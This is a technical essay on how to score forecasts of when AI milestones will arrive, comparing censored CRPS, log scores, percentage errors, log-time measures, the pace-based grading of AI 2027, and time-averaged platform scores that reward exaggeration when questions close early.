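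The log score's harshness is useful for rare events. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening within three years and a forecaster says 0.01%. When the forecast is scored on whether the disaster happens by year 3, this mistake raises the expected log penalty by about 65%, from 0.056 to 0.092. It raises the expected Brier score by only about 1%, and by even less at earlier dates if the shape of the curve is right, so it has little effect on CRPS. The log score is therefore better for testing whether forecasters can tell a small risk from a negligible one, though the test still requires many such forecasts.

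With complete curves and plenty of data, the log score may also better separate good models from slightly worse ones. Sonabend and colleagues compared nine models on simulated data, with 100 test sets of 1,000 cases. The log score distinguished models of similar quality more clearly than the weighted Brier score summed over time, which is close to a censored CRPS. The advantage shrank with smaller test sets. With 25 cases or fewer, a realistic size for an AI record, even the log score occasionally ranked a wrong model above the true one.

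The log score also needs a density, and few human forecasters provide one. If the scorer builds a curve by joining a few points, the density at the time of the event depends heavily on the joining method. Sonabend and colleagues found that using only 2% of the time points lowered the worst model's penalty from 3.07 to 2.50 and raised the true model's from 1.50 to 1.58. The order of the models hardly changed as long as all of them used the same points. When forecasters give probabilities for a series of dates, the scorer should therefore give everyone the same dates and score the probability of each interval between them.

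The censored CRPS is usually the safer main score for a small set of milestones with human forecasters. It works with single dates, ladders and full curves, it gives credit for near misses, and one reckless answer doesn't decide the ranking. Its main weakness is that it measures errors in years, so distant milestones can dominate the total once τ is long.

### Beliefs about later dates

A censored score at year 3 ignores what a forecaster predicted for later years, so it gives no incentive to forecast those years carefully. Late gave E a 12% chance of happening by year 3. Suppose two other forecasters copy Late's curve up to that date, but one puts the remaining 88% on year 4 and the other puts it on E never happening. If E hasn't happened by year 3, all three get a censored CRPS of 0.015 and a log penalty of 0.13.

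No scoring formula can fix this, because the data up to year 3 are equally likely under all three forecasts. Jonkers and colleagues point out that checking a five-year probability after two years relies on extrapolation. So does checking any median or 90th percentile beyond τ, though the scorer can tell whether the forecaster was right to place it after τ.

The later outcomes can reverse the ranking. If D happens in year 4 and E in year 5, the full CRPS over all five milestones will be 0.68 for Early and 2.57 for Late. If they happen in years 20 and 40, it will be 9.6 for Early and 4.5 for Late. Late's lead at year 3 is evidence about who had the better probabilities for the first three years, but it is evidence about the decades after that only if the same understanding of AI produced both parts of the curve.

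## Relative error, factor bands and errors that grow with the horizon

CRPS measures error in years, so distant milestones can outweigh near ones in the total. If a forecaster's beliefs are exactly right and follow an exponential curve with median m, their expected CRPS is m/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72m. Expected CRPS is also proportional to the median for any other shape of curve, as long as the forecasts differ only in how far the shape is stretched along the time axis. If Late's five curves were exactly right, milestone E would make up 52% of Late's expected total.

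Censoring changes the balance because the expected penalty up to the scoring date is 0.72 × m × F(τ)², and F(τ) is small for a distant milestone.

| Late's median (years) | Expected CRPS, complete data | Censored at year 3 | Censored at year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 2 (B) | 1.44 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| 4 (C) | 2.89 | 0.47 | 2.85 |
| 8 (D) | 5.77 | 0.30 | 4.94 |
| 16 (E) | 11.54 | 0.17 | 6.11 |

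A contributes about three times as much as E at year 3, but E contributes more than eight times as much as A at year 30. A scorer who updates the average every year with the same formula will therefore slowly shift its weight from near milestones to distant ones.

*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) shows how this affects rankings. Its example has two quantities, one with ten times the spread of the other, and a model that gets both slightly wrong. The same relative mistake worsens the average CRPS ten times as much when it is made on the more uncertain quantity. A rival model that predicts that quantity better will therefore usually rank higher, even if it is much worse on the other. The factor is also ten for absolute error and a hundred for squared error, while the log score penalizes the mistake equally for both quantities.

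Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where a score that ignored scale would give people in small counties more weight than people in large ones. Similarly, a company that loses money for every year its plans are off should score forecasts in years. But someone who wants to know which forecaster understands AI better has little reason to let one 16-year forecast outweigh several short ones.

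### Dividing by the outcome or by the forecast

Percentage errors are a possible remedy, but the two common versions don't reward honest forecasts. For a forecast date x and a true time t, one divides the error by the outcome, |x − t|/t, and the other divides it by the forecast, |x − t|/x.

Suppose a forecaster's belief about the time to a milestone is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the median is 5 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that the milestone takes between 1.8 and 13.6 years. Gneiting works out the best report under each measure. Dividing by the outcome weights the absolute error by 1/t, and weights that depend on the outcome distort the best report, as they did when only resolved milestones counted. The best report becomes the median of a distribution whose density is proportional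 to f(t)/t, where f is the forecaster's density. For a lognormal belief, that distribution is also lognormal, with median 5 × e^(−σ²), or 1.8 years.

Dividing by the forecast has the opposite effect. The error equals t × |1/x − 1/t|, which is an absolute error in 1/t with a weight of t. The best report is therefore the median of a distribution with density proportional to t × f(t), which is 5 × e^(σ²), or 13.6 years. A forecaster with the same belief should thus report opposite ends of the two-thirds range under the two measures. The distortion grows quickly with uncertainty. With σ = 0.5, the two reports would be 3.9 and 6.4 years.

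When the error is divided by the actual time to the milestone, a forecast that is too early can never be off by more than 100%. If a forecaster says 1 year and the milestone takes 10, the error is 90%. If the forecaster says 10 years and it takes 1, the error is 900%. Dividing by the forecast instead caps the error at 100% for forecasts that are too late.

If a forecaster believes the waiting time is exponentially distributed, dividing the error by the outcome makes the expected error infinite for every positive report. This is because the event has some chance of happening almost immediately, which would make the percentage error enormous. The only report that avoids this is "now", which is always exactly 100% wrong. If the error is divided by the forecast instead, the report with the lowest expected error is finite, at 2.4 times the median.

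Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price to demonstrate the problem. A "statistician" knew the process and reported the true mean each day. Without looking at any data, an "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's average error was about a twentieth of the statistician's when Gneiting divided errors by the outcome, and the optimist had the lowest average error when he divided by the forecast. Percentage error is popular nonetheless. In three surveys of businesses and organisations published between 1995 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

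This method also works for Early and Late if the scorer caps forecasts and outcomes at year 3. Dividing by the outcome gives average errors of 17% for Early and 31% for Late, while dividing by the forecast gives 25% and 18%. Without the cap, the scorer can't calculate the errors for D and E. Early's two-year forecast for D, for example, could turn out to be wrong by anywhere from 33% to 100% of the outcome.

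### Counting forecasts within a factor of two

A factor band is a cruder rule that many people find more natural. It counts a forecast as right if it is within a set factor of the true time, and wrong otherwise. Gneiting discusses one such rule, proposed by the statisticians Henderson, Jones and Stare, which uses a factor of two for predictions of how long patients will live. They argued that most people would accept a prediction of two months as reasonably accurate if the patient died between one and four months later.

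For a forecaster, the best report is the date whose band has the highest chance of containing the event. With an exponential belief and a factor of two, that chance is

F(2x) − F(x/2) = 2^(−x/(2m)) − 2^(−2x/m),

which is highest at x = 4m/3. Someone whose median is 6 years should therefore say 8. The temptation is weak, since this raises the chance of being right only from 45.7% to 47.2%. With a lognormal belief there is no temptation at all, because the best band is centred on the median.

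Bands have worse problems than this small bias. A forecast that is off by a factor of 2.1 scores the same as one that is off by a factor of 50. The rule also gives forecasters no reason to say how sure they are. Suppose one forecaster is 95% sure that a milestone will take about two years. Another gives two years a 55% chance and thinks it will otherwise take twenty. Both maximize their expected score by saying "two years", so a reader can't tell their beliefs apart. If the second forecaster's 55% fell to 45%, their best answer would jump from two years to twenty.

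Combining a tolerance band with a full probability distribution doesn't solve this. Until its 2018/19 edition, the FluSight Challenge, a US influenza forecasting contest, used a log score that also counted the probability on neighbouring outcomes, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes. For milestones, such a score might count all the probability within one year of the true year. A forecaster who thinks that years 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely would then get the best expected score by putting 100% on year 5. The band would contain all of the probability whichever of the three years was correct, so the penalty would be zero. The honest forecast would receive an average penalty of 0.27.

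### Bands and unresolved milestones

At year 3, Early and Late have both been right within a factor of two on A, B and C, although Late's forecast for A was off by exactly a factor of two. The band for Early's forecast on D runs from year 1 to year 4, so the forecast will still be right if D happens in the next year. The other three forecasts for D and E are also open. If a milestone hasn't happened by the end of a forecast's band, we can already score that forecast as wrong, but we can't score a forecast as right until its milestone happens.

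If the scorer leaves out the open cases, the two forecasters tie at three out of three. If the band is narrowed to a factor of 1.5, Early gets three out of four and Late gets one out of three. Early is scored on one more case because its band for D now ends at year 3, so D counts as a miss for Early but is still open for Late.

Counting open cases as wrong or as right doesn't work either. If they count as wrong, forecasters have no reason to report a date later than 1.5 years, half of τ, because a later date makes the band start later and successes after year 3 don't count. If they count as right, a report of 1.5 years is again very attractive, because its band is the earliest one still open at year 3. Late would do best to report 1.5 years for all five milestones, including E, which Late expects to take sixteen years.

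No scoring rule can fix this completely. Taggart and colleagues note that the centre of a band, like a mean, can't be scored honestly with only the data up to τ, because it can depend on what the forecaster expects later. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 40% chance that a milestone happens at year 1. If it doesn't, one expects it at year 5 and the other thinks it will never happen. With a factor of two, the first should name a date of at least 2.5 years, so that the band includes year 5, while the second should name one between 6 months and 2 years, so that it includes year 1. Data up to year 3 can't show which of them is right about year 5.

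### The experience of software estimators

People who estimate how much work a software project will take have used both kinds of measure for decades. Their standard statistics were the mean relative error, with the true effort as the divisor, and the share of estimates within 25% of the true effort. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) concluded in *What accuracy statistics really measure* that neither statistic measures accuracy. The mean relative error describes how spread out the ratios of estimated to actual effort are, and the within-25% rate describes how sharply peaked their distribution is.

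Suppose one estimator is always exactly 40% too high, which gives a mean relative error of 40% and a within-25% rate of zero. Another is exactly right half the time and 60% too low the other half, with no way to tell in advance which it will be. The second has a mean relative error of 30% and a within-25% rate of 50%, so it scores better on both measures. But a manager who has noticed the first estimator's pattern can divide its figures by 1.4 and get perfect estimates, and has no such correction for the second.

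Kitchenham and colleagues recommend looking at the whole distribution of the ratios, including its centre and skew. The centre shows whether estimates are generally too high or too low, which a manager can correct, and the spread shows how much error remains after that correction. Later tests in the same field found that several popular accuracy measures were unreliable for choosing the better of two competing linear models.

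Mean relative error distorts estimates more than the within-25% rate does. For the lognormal belief with a median of 5 years, a forecaster would report 1.8 years to minimise the mean relative error and 4.8 years to maximise the chance of being within 25%. In software, this downward push leads to promises to finish too soon. The main flaw of the within-25% rate is that it discards information.

### Measuring time by its logarithm

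Honest scores can also treat errors as ratios. The simplest takes logarithms of the capped forecast and the capped outcome before subtracting:

|ln min(x, τ) − ln min(t, τ)|.

The log error gives the same penalty, ln 2 or 0.69, to a forecast of half the true time and a forecast of double it. The best report is still the median, because the median of the logarithm is the logarithm of the median. Taggart and colleagues prove that, for any percentile, the score still rewards honest reports under censoring if the scorer replaces time with any scale that always increases up to τ. For moderate errors, the log error is close to the percentage error measured against the average of forecast and outcome, which is 67% for an error by a factor of two.

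| Milestone | Early's capped log error | Late's capped log error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.405 | 0.288 |
| C | 0.223 | 0.182 |
| D | 0.405 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.207 | 0.233 |

Early wins on this score, although Late won by 0.30 to 0.40 when the capped error was in years. Late expected A in a year and it took six months, which is a small error in years but a factor of two, now the largest error in the table. Early's miss on D was the largest in years, but a forecast of year 2 against an outcome of "3 or later" is so far only a factor of 1.5. Both scores reward honest medians, but they weight the two forecasters' mistakes differently.

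For full curves, the equivalent is a censored CRPS with a weight of 1/s:

∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² (1/s) ds.

This is the ordinary CRPS on a logarithmic time axis, where the distance from 6 months to 1 year is the same as from 8 to 16 years. With complete data, an exponential forecast that matches the true distribution has an expected penalty of 0.69, whatever its median. A scorer who has only probabilities for a series of dates can get a similar result by choosing dates at equal ratios, such as 6 months, 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, and adding their Brier scores with equal weights.

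On this score, Early gets 0.248 and Late gets 0.172, so Late is ahead again. Early's curves gave D a 65% chance and E a 41% chance of having happened by year 3, and the score penalizes both. The medians alone show only that Early's forecast for D is too early by a factor of 1.5 so far.

When the scoring date is early, log-time gives near milestones even more weight relative to distant ones. If Late's curves were exactly right, the expected penalty at year 3 would be 0.65 for A and 0.12 for E, compared with 0.55 and 0.17 under the ordinary censored CRPS. Censoring already takes most of the weight away from distant milestones, and the factor of 1/s takes away more. Log-time is most useful later, when many long forecasts have resolved and would otherwise dominate the average.

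### What changed for COVID-19 forecasts

The best evidence on how much the scale matters comes from epidemiology, where the numbers also span several orders of magnitude. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) rescored forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. They compared seven models that had submitted forecasts regularly between March 2021 and December 2022, using a close approximation to CRPS, first on the raw counts and then on their logarithms.

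On the raw counts, doubling the number predicted by the project's combined forecast raised its score by roughly 80%, so large countries and the peaks of waves dominated the averages. On the log scale, the link between size and score nearly disappeared, and the remaining link slightly favoured small numbers.

For any single forecast, the raw and log scales mostly ranked the models in the same order. Rankings by average score changed much more, because the averages combine targets of very different sizes. The raw scale heavily penalized models that kept predicting a rise after a peak, and the log scale penalized them less. The log scale gave a larger penalty to models that missed the start of a wave, when numbers were still low. The combined forecast came first on both scales, so the change of scale affected the ranking of individual models more than the advice to use the combination.

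These were forecasts of how many people would fall ill, not when something would happen, so the effect may be a different size for AI milestones. The mechanism should still apply, since it requires only targets of different sizes and forecasters who are good at different ones. Bosse and colleagues suggest reporting scores on both the log and natural scales, which seems right for milestones too. If the same forecaster leads on both, the choice of scale doesn't matter, and if the lead changes, one forecaster is better on near dates and the other on far ones.

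### Scaled CRPS and unsafe kinds of rescaling

Bolin and Wallin propose another solution, the scaled CRPS, which divides the error by the forecast's own spread. Written as a penalty, it is

E|X − t| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, in units of how far apart the forecast's own draws usually are. A forecaster who admitted to great uncertainty is charged less for a large miss. That alone would reward vagueness, so the second term charges for the spread. Together they make a proper score, which a scorer can compute from a set of simulated scenarios as easily as the ordinary CRPS.

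To handle unresolved milestones, the scorer caps X, X′ and t at τ. At year 3, Early then scores 0.81 and Late 0.59. But when a milestone is remote, a forecast may put almost all of its probability after τ. Its capped spread is then close to zero, and the logarithm becomes a large negative number. Late's penalty for E is 0.01. A median of 1,000 years instead of 16 would have lowered it to −2.04, enough to move Late's average by 0.41. With that median, if E had happened after 18 months, the penalty would have been nearly 240. The score is still proper, but as with the log score, one extreme forecast can decide a small comparison. Bosse and colleagues also object that, unlike an error in log-time, the score has no simple interpretation.

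Several other rescaling methods look similar but make a proper score improper. One is dividing by the outcome. Another is taking the logarithm of the CRPS, which gave overconfident forecasts the best scores when Bosse and colleagues simulated it. Bolin and Wallin warn that skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast and divide by the reference score, are also improper in general. Bosse and colleagues agree, but note that the practice is well established and that most people consider it harmless.

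To be safe, the scale should not depend on the forecast being scored or on anything still unknown when the forecaster makes it. For instance, a scorer could divide each milestone's penalty by the median wait predicted in a survey published beforehand. This would reduce the weight of distant milestones without giving forecasters a reason to change their forecasts.

The running example shows how much depends on the choice:

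| Score at year 3 (lower is better) | Early | Late | Rewards honest reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped error in years | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes |
| Capped error divided by outcome | 0.17 | 0.31 | no |
| Capped error divided by forecast | 0.25 | 0.18 | no |
| Capped error in log-time | 0.207 | 0.233 | yes |
| Censored CRPS | 0.324 | 0.233 | yes |
| Censored CRPS with weight 1/s | 0.248 | 0.172 | yes |
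| Censored scaled CRPS | 0.81 | 0.59 | yes |

### When the clock starts

Ratios of predicted to actual waiting times depend on the starting date, which can change which forecast scores better. Suppose one forecaster predicts a milestone for January 2028, another predicts it for January 2034, and it happens in January 2030. Counting from January 2026, the predicted waits are 2 and 8 years and the actual wait is 4, so both forecasts are off by a factor of two. Counting from January 2025, the predicted waits are 3 and 9 years and the actual wait is 5, so the earlier forecast scores better. Counting from January 2027, the predicted waits are 1 and 7 years and the actual wait is 3, so the later forecast scores better. The errors in years are 2 and 4 for any starting date.

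The day of the forecast is the natural starting point because the forecaster's uncertainty begins then, but using it makes forecasts made at different times hard to compare. Suppose a milestone arrives in January 2030. Someone who predicted January 2028 in January 2026 was off by a factor of two, and someone who repeated that prediction a year later was off by a factor of three. The second person deserves a worse score for ignoring a year of evidence, but it is far from obvious that the score should be worse by this much.

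Very short waits are also a problem. If a milestone happens the day after someone forecasts that it will take a month, the forecast is off by a factor of 30 and gets the same penalty as a forecast of 30 years for something that takes one. If a milestone had already happened by the day of the forecast, as three in the 2022 expert survey had, the wait is zero or negative and has no logarithm.

The usual fix is to add a small amount a to every time before taking logarithms, so the error is the difference between ln(x + a) and ln(t + a). Bosse and colleagues did this with their counts, some of which were zero. Their rule of thumb is that the offset matters little for numbers more than five times a. An offset of one month would therefore hardly affect waits of more than five months. Too small an offset gives tiny numbers too much influence. When Bosse and colleagues tried 0.001 instead of 1, the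 smallest locations got the most weight.

Adding an offset is the same as starting the clock earlier, so it can change the ranking in the same way. An offset of one year reduces Early's log error from 0.207 to 0.133 and Late's from 0.233 to 0.121, which puts Late ahead. The ranking switches at an offset of about four months. Any offset is fair if the scorer fixes it before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, the scorer could try several and publish the one that makes a preferred forecaster win.

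### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

The best-known use of ratios in AI forecasting is a running assessment of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means things take twice as long as predicted. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 0.65 for measurable quantities.

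OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reached that level in June. The predicted wait was about two months and the actual wait about six, so the valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

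This method has an advantage over scoring milestones, because it can use progress towards a milestone that nobody has reached. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the way from 72% to 85%. Someone who scored only the milestone would miss that progress and record only that 85% hadn't been reached yet. But a grader who measures pace has to assume what the path between the two points should look like.

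A pace is the ratio of the predicted wait to the actual wait, the same ratio that Kitchenham and colleagues studied, and it has the same pitfalls. Judging a scenario by how far its pace is from 100% means using percentage error with the outcome as the divisor. A scenario that is twice too fast then looks 50% off, while one that is twice too slow looks 100% off. Averaging paces can also mislead. If one quantity moves at half the predicted pace and another at double, the average pace is 1.25, which makes progress look ahead of schedule. Averaging the inverse ratios, actual wait divided by predicted wait, also gives 1.25, which makes progress look behind schedule. Averaging the logarithms is more sensible because the two errors cancel out.

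The choice of what to average matters even more. The 65% figure comes from first combining the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which it considers less informative about AI's capabilities. That argument is reasonable, but the choice can move the arrival of superintelligence by about a year. In the scenario, the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 84%, from spring 2027 to mid-2028.

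One prediction had two different grades because it had two versions. The time horizon that METR measures was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error. Anyone grading forecasts by pace should therefore decide in advance which document counts as the forecast.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated the assessment to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. The group had also changed the list of predictions since February. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. Determining how much of the rise reflects faster progress would require calculating both assessments on the same list.

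The group also acknowledges in the update that pace is an unnatural way to describe one of its measures, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The group had lowered its estimate of what that speed-up was when the scenario began, so part of the gap between the real figure and the scenario comes from a lower starting point rather than slower growth. Extending a single pace into the future would wrongly treat the error in the starting point as a delay that keeps growing.

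The group does extend it. Its formula divides the wait from April 2025 to the scenario's date for the "automated coder" by the pace. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. A pace of 75% gives mid-2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, notes that 60% would give early 2028. A manager would make the same correction for an estimator who is always 40% too high, and it works well only if the ratios are similar. In the February assessment they varied widely, with the valuation moving at about a third of the predicted pace and revenue slightly ahead of schedule. The group treats this as one of several methods.

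A pace also gives no information about probabilities. AI 2027 describes a single path, which not all of its authors considered the most likely one. Its timelines model included runs that matched the scenario, with a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, but Eli Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in spring 2028, about a year later than in the scenario and about two years earlier than Lifland's median.

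## Updated forecasts and questions that close early

Early and Late each made one forecast and never revised it. Forecasting websites let people revise their forecasts, so the same person may give a milestone a 20% chance in January and a 60% chance in June. Most sites combine these into a single score by counting each forecast as current until its author replaces it. Once the outcome is known, they score the forecast that was current on each day and average the daily scores.

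Metaculus' Baseline score is a rescaled log score in which higher is better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome gets 100 × (1 + log₂ p), so 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster skips the first day, says 40% on the second, and raises this to 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

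Metaculus adopted time-averaging in October 2016. According to Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016), the main advantage is that it rewards people for being right for as long as possible, "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". It also rewards diligence, which Metaculus acknowledges makes it harder to measure judgement. If nothing happens, the chance that a milestone arrives by December usually falls every month, and someone who forgets to lower their forecast will score badly even if the original forecast was excellent.

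### Questions that can close early only with "yes"

Like the back-test question about a Sudanese civil war, a question about whether an AI system will do something by the end of 2028 can resolve "yes" on any day but usually can't resolve "no" before the deadline. If a site averages the daily scores until the question closes, the average covers a few weeks when the event happens soon and several years when it doesn't happen by the deadline.

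Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that this makes the score improper. They were writing about Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and other sites that ran on Cultivate Labs' software. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves "no" at the end of the year. A forecaster reports a probability p for the first two weeks, then 0 if the question is still open.

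- If the event happens, the question closes after two weeks and the average Brier score is (1 − p)².
- If it doesn't, those two weeks are only 2/52 of the average, which is (2/52)p².

The expected penalty is therefore

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74. Someone who believes 10% should report 74%, which cuts the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026.

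In general, let b be the forecaster's belief that the event will happen in an opening stretch, and let w be that stretch's share of the question's scheduled life. If the event can't happen later, the best report during the stretch is

b / (b + (1 − b)w).

This is the same as dividing the forecaster's odds by w. In the example, w is 1/26, so odds of 1 to 9 become 26 to 9. If w is small enough, the best report is close to 100% however unlikely the event is. For a 1% belief and one day of a two-year question, the formula gives 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, because they entered the 1% as 1.)

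Most milestones could arrive on any day, in which case the distortion shrinks as the question gets older. Suppose a site asks whether milestone E will happen by year 3 and scores forecasts daily. Late believes the chance is 12%, but would do best to report 52% on the first day. After a year without E, Late would believe 8% and do best to report 13%. Someone who saw only the reports would think Late had become much less confident that E would happen by year 3, when Late's belief had fallen by only 4 percentage points.

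Questions whose answer is a date have the same problem. If the event happens at time t and the site averages scores only up to then, the first day's forecast gets a weight proportional to 1/t. The best first-day report therefore has a density proportional to f(t)/t, which favours early dates, as dividing errors by the outcome does.

### What happened on Good Judgment Open

As evidence that this affects real forecasts, Sempere and Lawsen cite a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They argue that the consensus forecast was much too high at the start. For comparison, they plotted a forecast that began at 66% and assumed the chance of Prayut leaving was the same every day. It would still have been 42% halfway through the six months, whereas the real consensus followed a very different path. Sempere and Lawsen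 doubt that anyone inflated their forecasts on purpose. They suggest that people who happen to forecast this way rise in the rankings, and that others learn from their own scores.

This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single question that the critics picked. Nobody knows what the right probability was at the start, and a political crisis that faded would have produced a similar curve. A stronger test would be to group many questions of this type by their early forecasts and check how many in each group resolved "yes".

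The flaw could also have affected research on forecasting. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, partly by pushing its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100% ("extremizing"). An improper score can reward this even when the original forecast is right. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question's life and can't happen later. Reporting 75% instead of 60% in the first half lowers the expected penalty from 0.168 to 0.150, although the expected ordinary Brier score would rise from 0.24 to 0.26. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the project's findings was small, because its lead over the other teams was much larger than the gains in their examples.

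Good Judgment said that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the tournament, but that other participants had voted against a correction. It also said that the private platform for its professional forecasters has a proper score.

It is unclear whether the public site has changed its rule since then. In reply to the criticisms, a Cultivate Labs developer who posts as BenRoesch wrote that forecasters "can accumulate points each day" by beating the crowd, but didn't mention early closing. Scoring people relative to the crowd doesn't by itself remove the incentive to exaggerate, because it only subtracts a number that the forecaster doesn't control. The incentive disappears if the final score is the total of the daily points, because the first day then counts the same however long the question stays open, but it remains if the site divides that total by the number of days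 the question was open. The same doubt applies to other sites with relative Brier scores, such as the one described in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Fixing each day's weight in advance

Metaculus averages over the whole scheduled life of a question. If the question resolves early, every remaining day counts as zero, which Metaculus calls score truncation. In the two-week example, the first two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 whether or not the event happens. The expected penalty becomes

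(2/52) × [0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p²],

which is lowest at the honest 10%. Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same repair.

Metaculus gives an example using its Baseline score. Alex has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing the job immediately. If Alex passes, there is a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Someone gaming the score would forecast 99% this week and 5% afterwards.

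| Expected score (higher is better) | Average until the question closes | Average over the full year |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | +36 | +56 |
| Gaming the score | +68 | +48 |

The remedy also changes the gap between Early and Late. Suppose a site asks whether each of the five milestones will happen by year 3, and both forecasters continually update along their own curves. At time s, each reports the chance that the milestone will happen in the time left, 1 − 2^(−(3 − s)/median). These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

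| Milestone | Question closes (year) | Early, until closing | Late, until closing | Early, full three years | Late, full three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.053 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.110 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.336 | 0.562 | 0.280 | 0.469 |
| D | 3 | 0.177 | 0.019 | 0.177 | 0.019 |
| E | 3 | 0.062 | 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.005 |
| Average | | 0.126 | 0.166 | 0.109 | 0.121 |

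Early leads under both methods, but its lead falls from 0.040 to 0.012 when each day has a fixed weight. Averaging until closing gives extra weight to the milestones that happened, where Early scores best.

Early leads only because both forecasters updated. If they had kept their first forecasts for the full three years, Late would have led by 0.085 to 0.139. Updating helps Early on D, where Early's 65% forecast falls towards zero as the deadline approaches. It hurts Late on C, where Late's forecast had dropped from 41% to 8% by the time C happened. Comparing someone who updates with someone who doesn't therefore tests something different from comparing their original forecasts.

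On a penalty scale, where zero is the best possible score, the added zeros would unduly improve the averages of people who answered many questions that closed early. Zeros for questions too new to score would have the same kind of effect. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, zero means no better than chance, so the added zeros pull both good and bad scores towards zero.

Metaculus once used a different weight that depended on the outcome, giving 50% more points on questions that resolved after their closing date. If only a "yes" can come early, this bonus favours "no". Assuming it applied to losses as well as gains, someone who believed the probability was 50% would have maximised their expected score by reporting 40%. Metaculus dropped the bonus for questions closing after 30 April 2022.

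### Why correct forecasts earn tiny scores

Truncation gives very small scores to forecasters who correctly predict an early event. In the Alex example, if Alex lost the job this week, a forecaster who said 99% would score only +2, because the other 51 weeks count as zero.

The effect is much larger for AI questions with distant closing dates. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) asked about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test made of visual puzzles. The question opened on 24 July 2024 and was due to close on 31 December 2199, but it resolved on 20 December 2024, after 149 days, or 0.23% of its scheduled life. The highest possible Baseline score for a date is 183, so nobody could have earned more than about 0.43, and the crowd earned 0.4.

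If the question had been due to close at the end of 2030, the same 149 days would have been 6.3% of its scheduled length, and the maximum would have been nearly 12. The closing date therefore affects how much a question counts in a total, regardless of anyone's skill. An analyst can correct this by multiplying each average by the question's scheduled length, which gives the sum of the daily scores. The score stays proper because that length was fixed in advance. Dividing by the time the question was actually open would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

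Metaculus also reports a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the question. Participants' Peer scores add up to zero, and they shrink in the same way after an early resolution. The crowd's Peer score on the puzzle question was 0.0.

### Density, range and axis

To compute the log score for a date question, Metaculus measures the question's range on an axis of length 1, so a completely flat forecast within the range has a density of 1. The Baseline score is

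100 × (ln(density) − ln(baseline)) / 2.

The baseline density is 1 if dates outside the range are impossible. If one end of the range is open, the baseline puts 5% of its probability beyond that end and has a density of 0.95 inside the range. If both ends are open, the density inside is 0.9.

Before scoring, Metaculus adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, which spreads about 1% of probability evenly over the range. This removes the log score's infinite penalties and limits the worst possible score to about −230, but the score then barely distinguishes a forecaster who considers a date extremely unlikely from one who rules it out.

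Dates beyond an open end have no density, because forecasters don't draw their curves that far. If the outcome falls there, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes-or-no question about whether the date is beyond the range, using the total probability the forecaster put there. This is the censored log score with the end of the range as the scoring date. For example, the range for Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024), a question about a puzzle game, ends in January 2040. The crowd put 3.3% beyond that date, and the baseline puts 5% there. If no AI agent has won by then, the crowd's forecast would score 50 × ln(0.033/0.05), or about −21.

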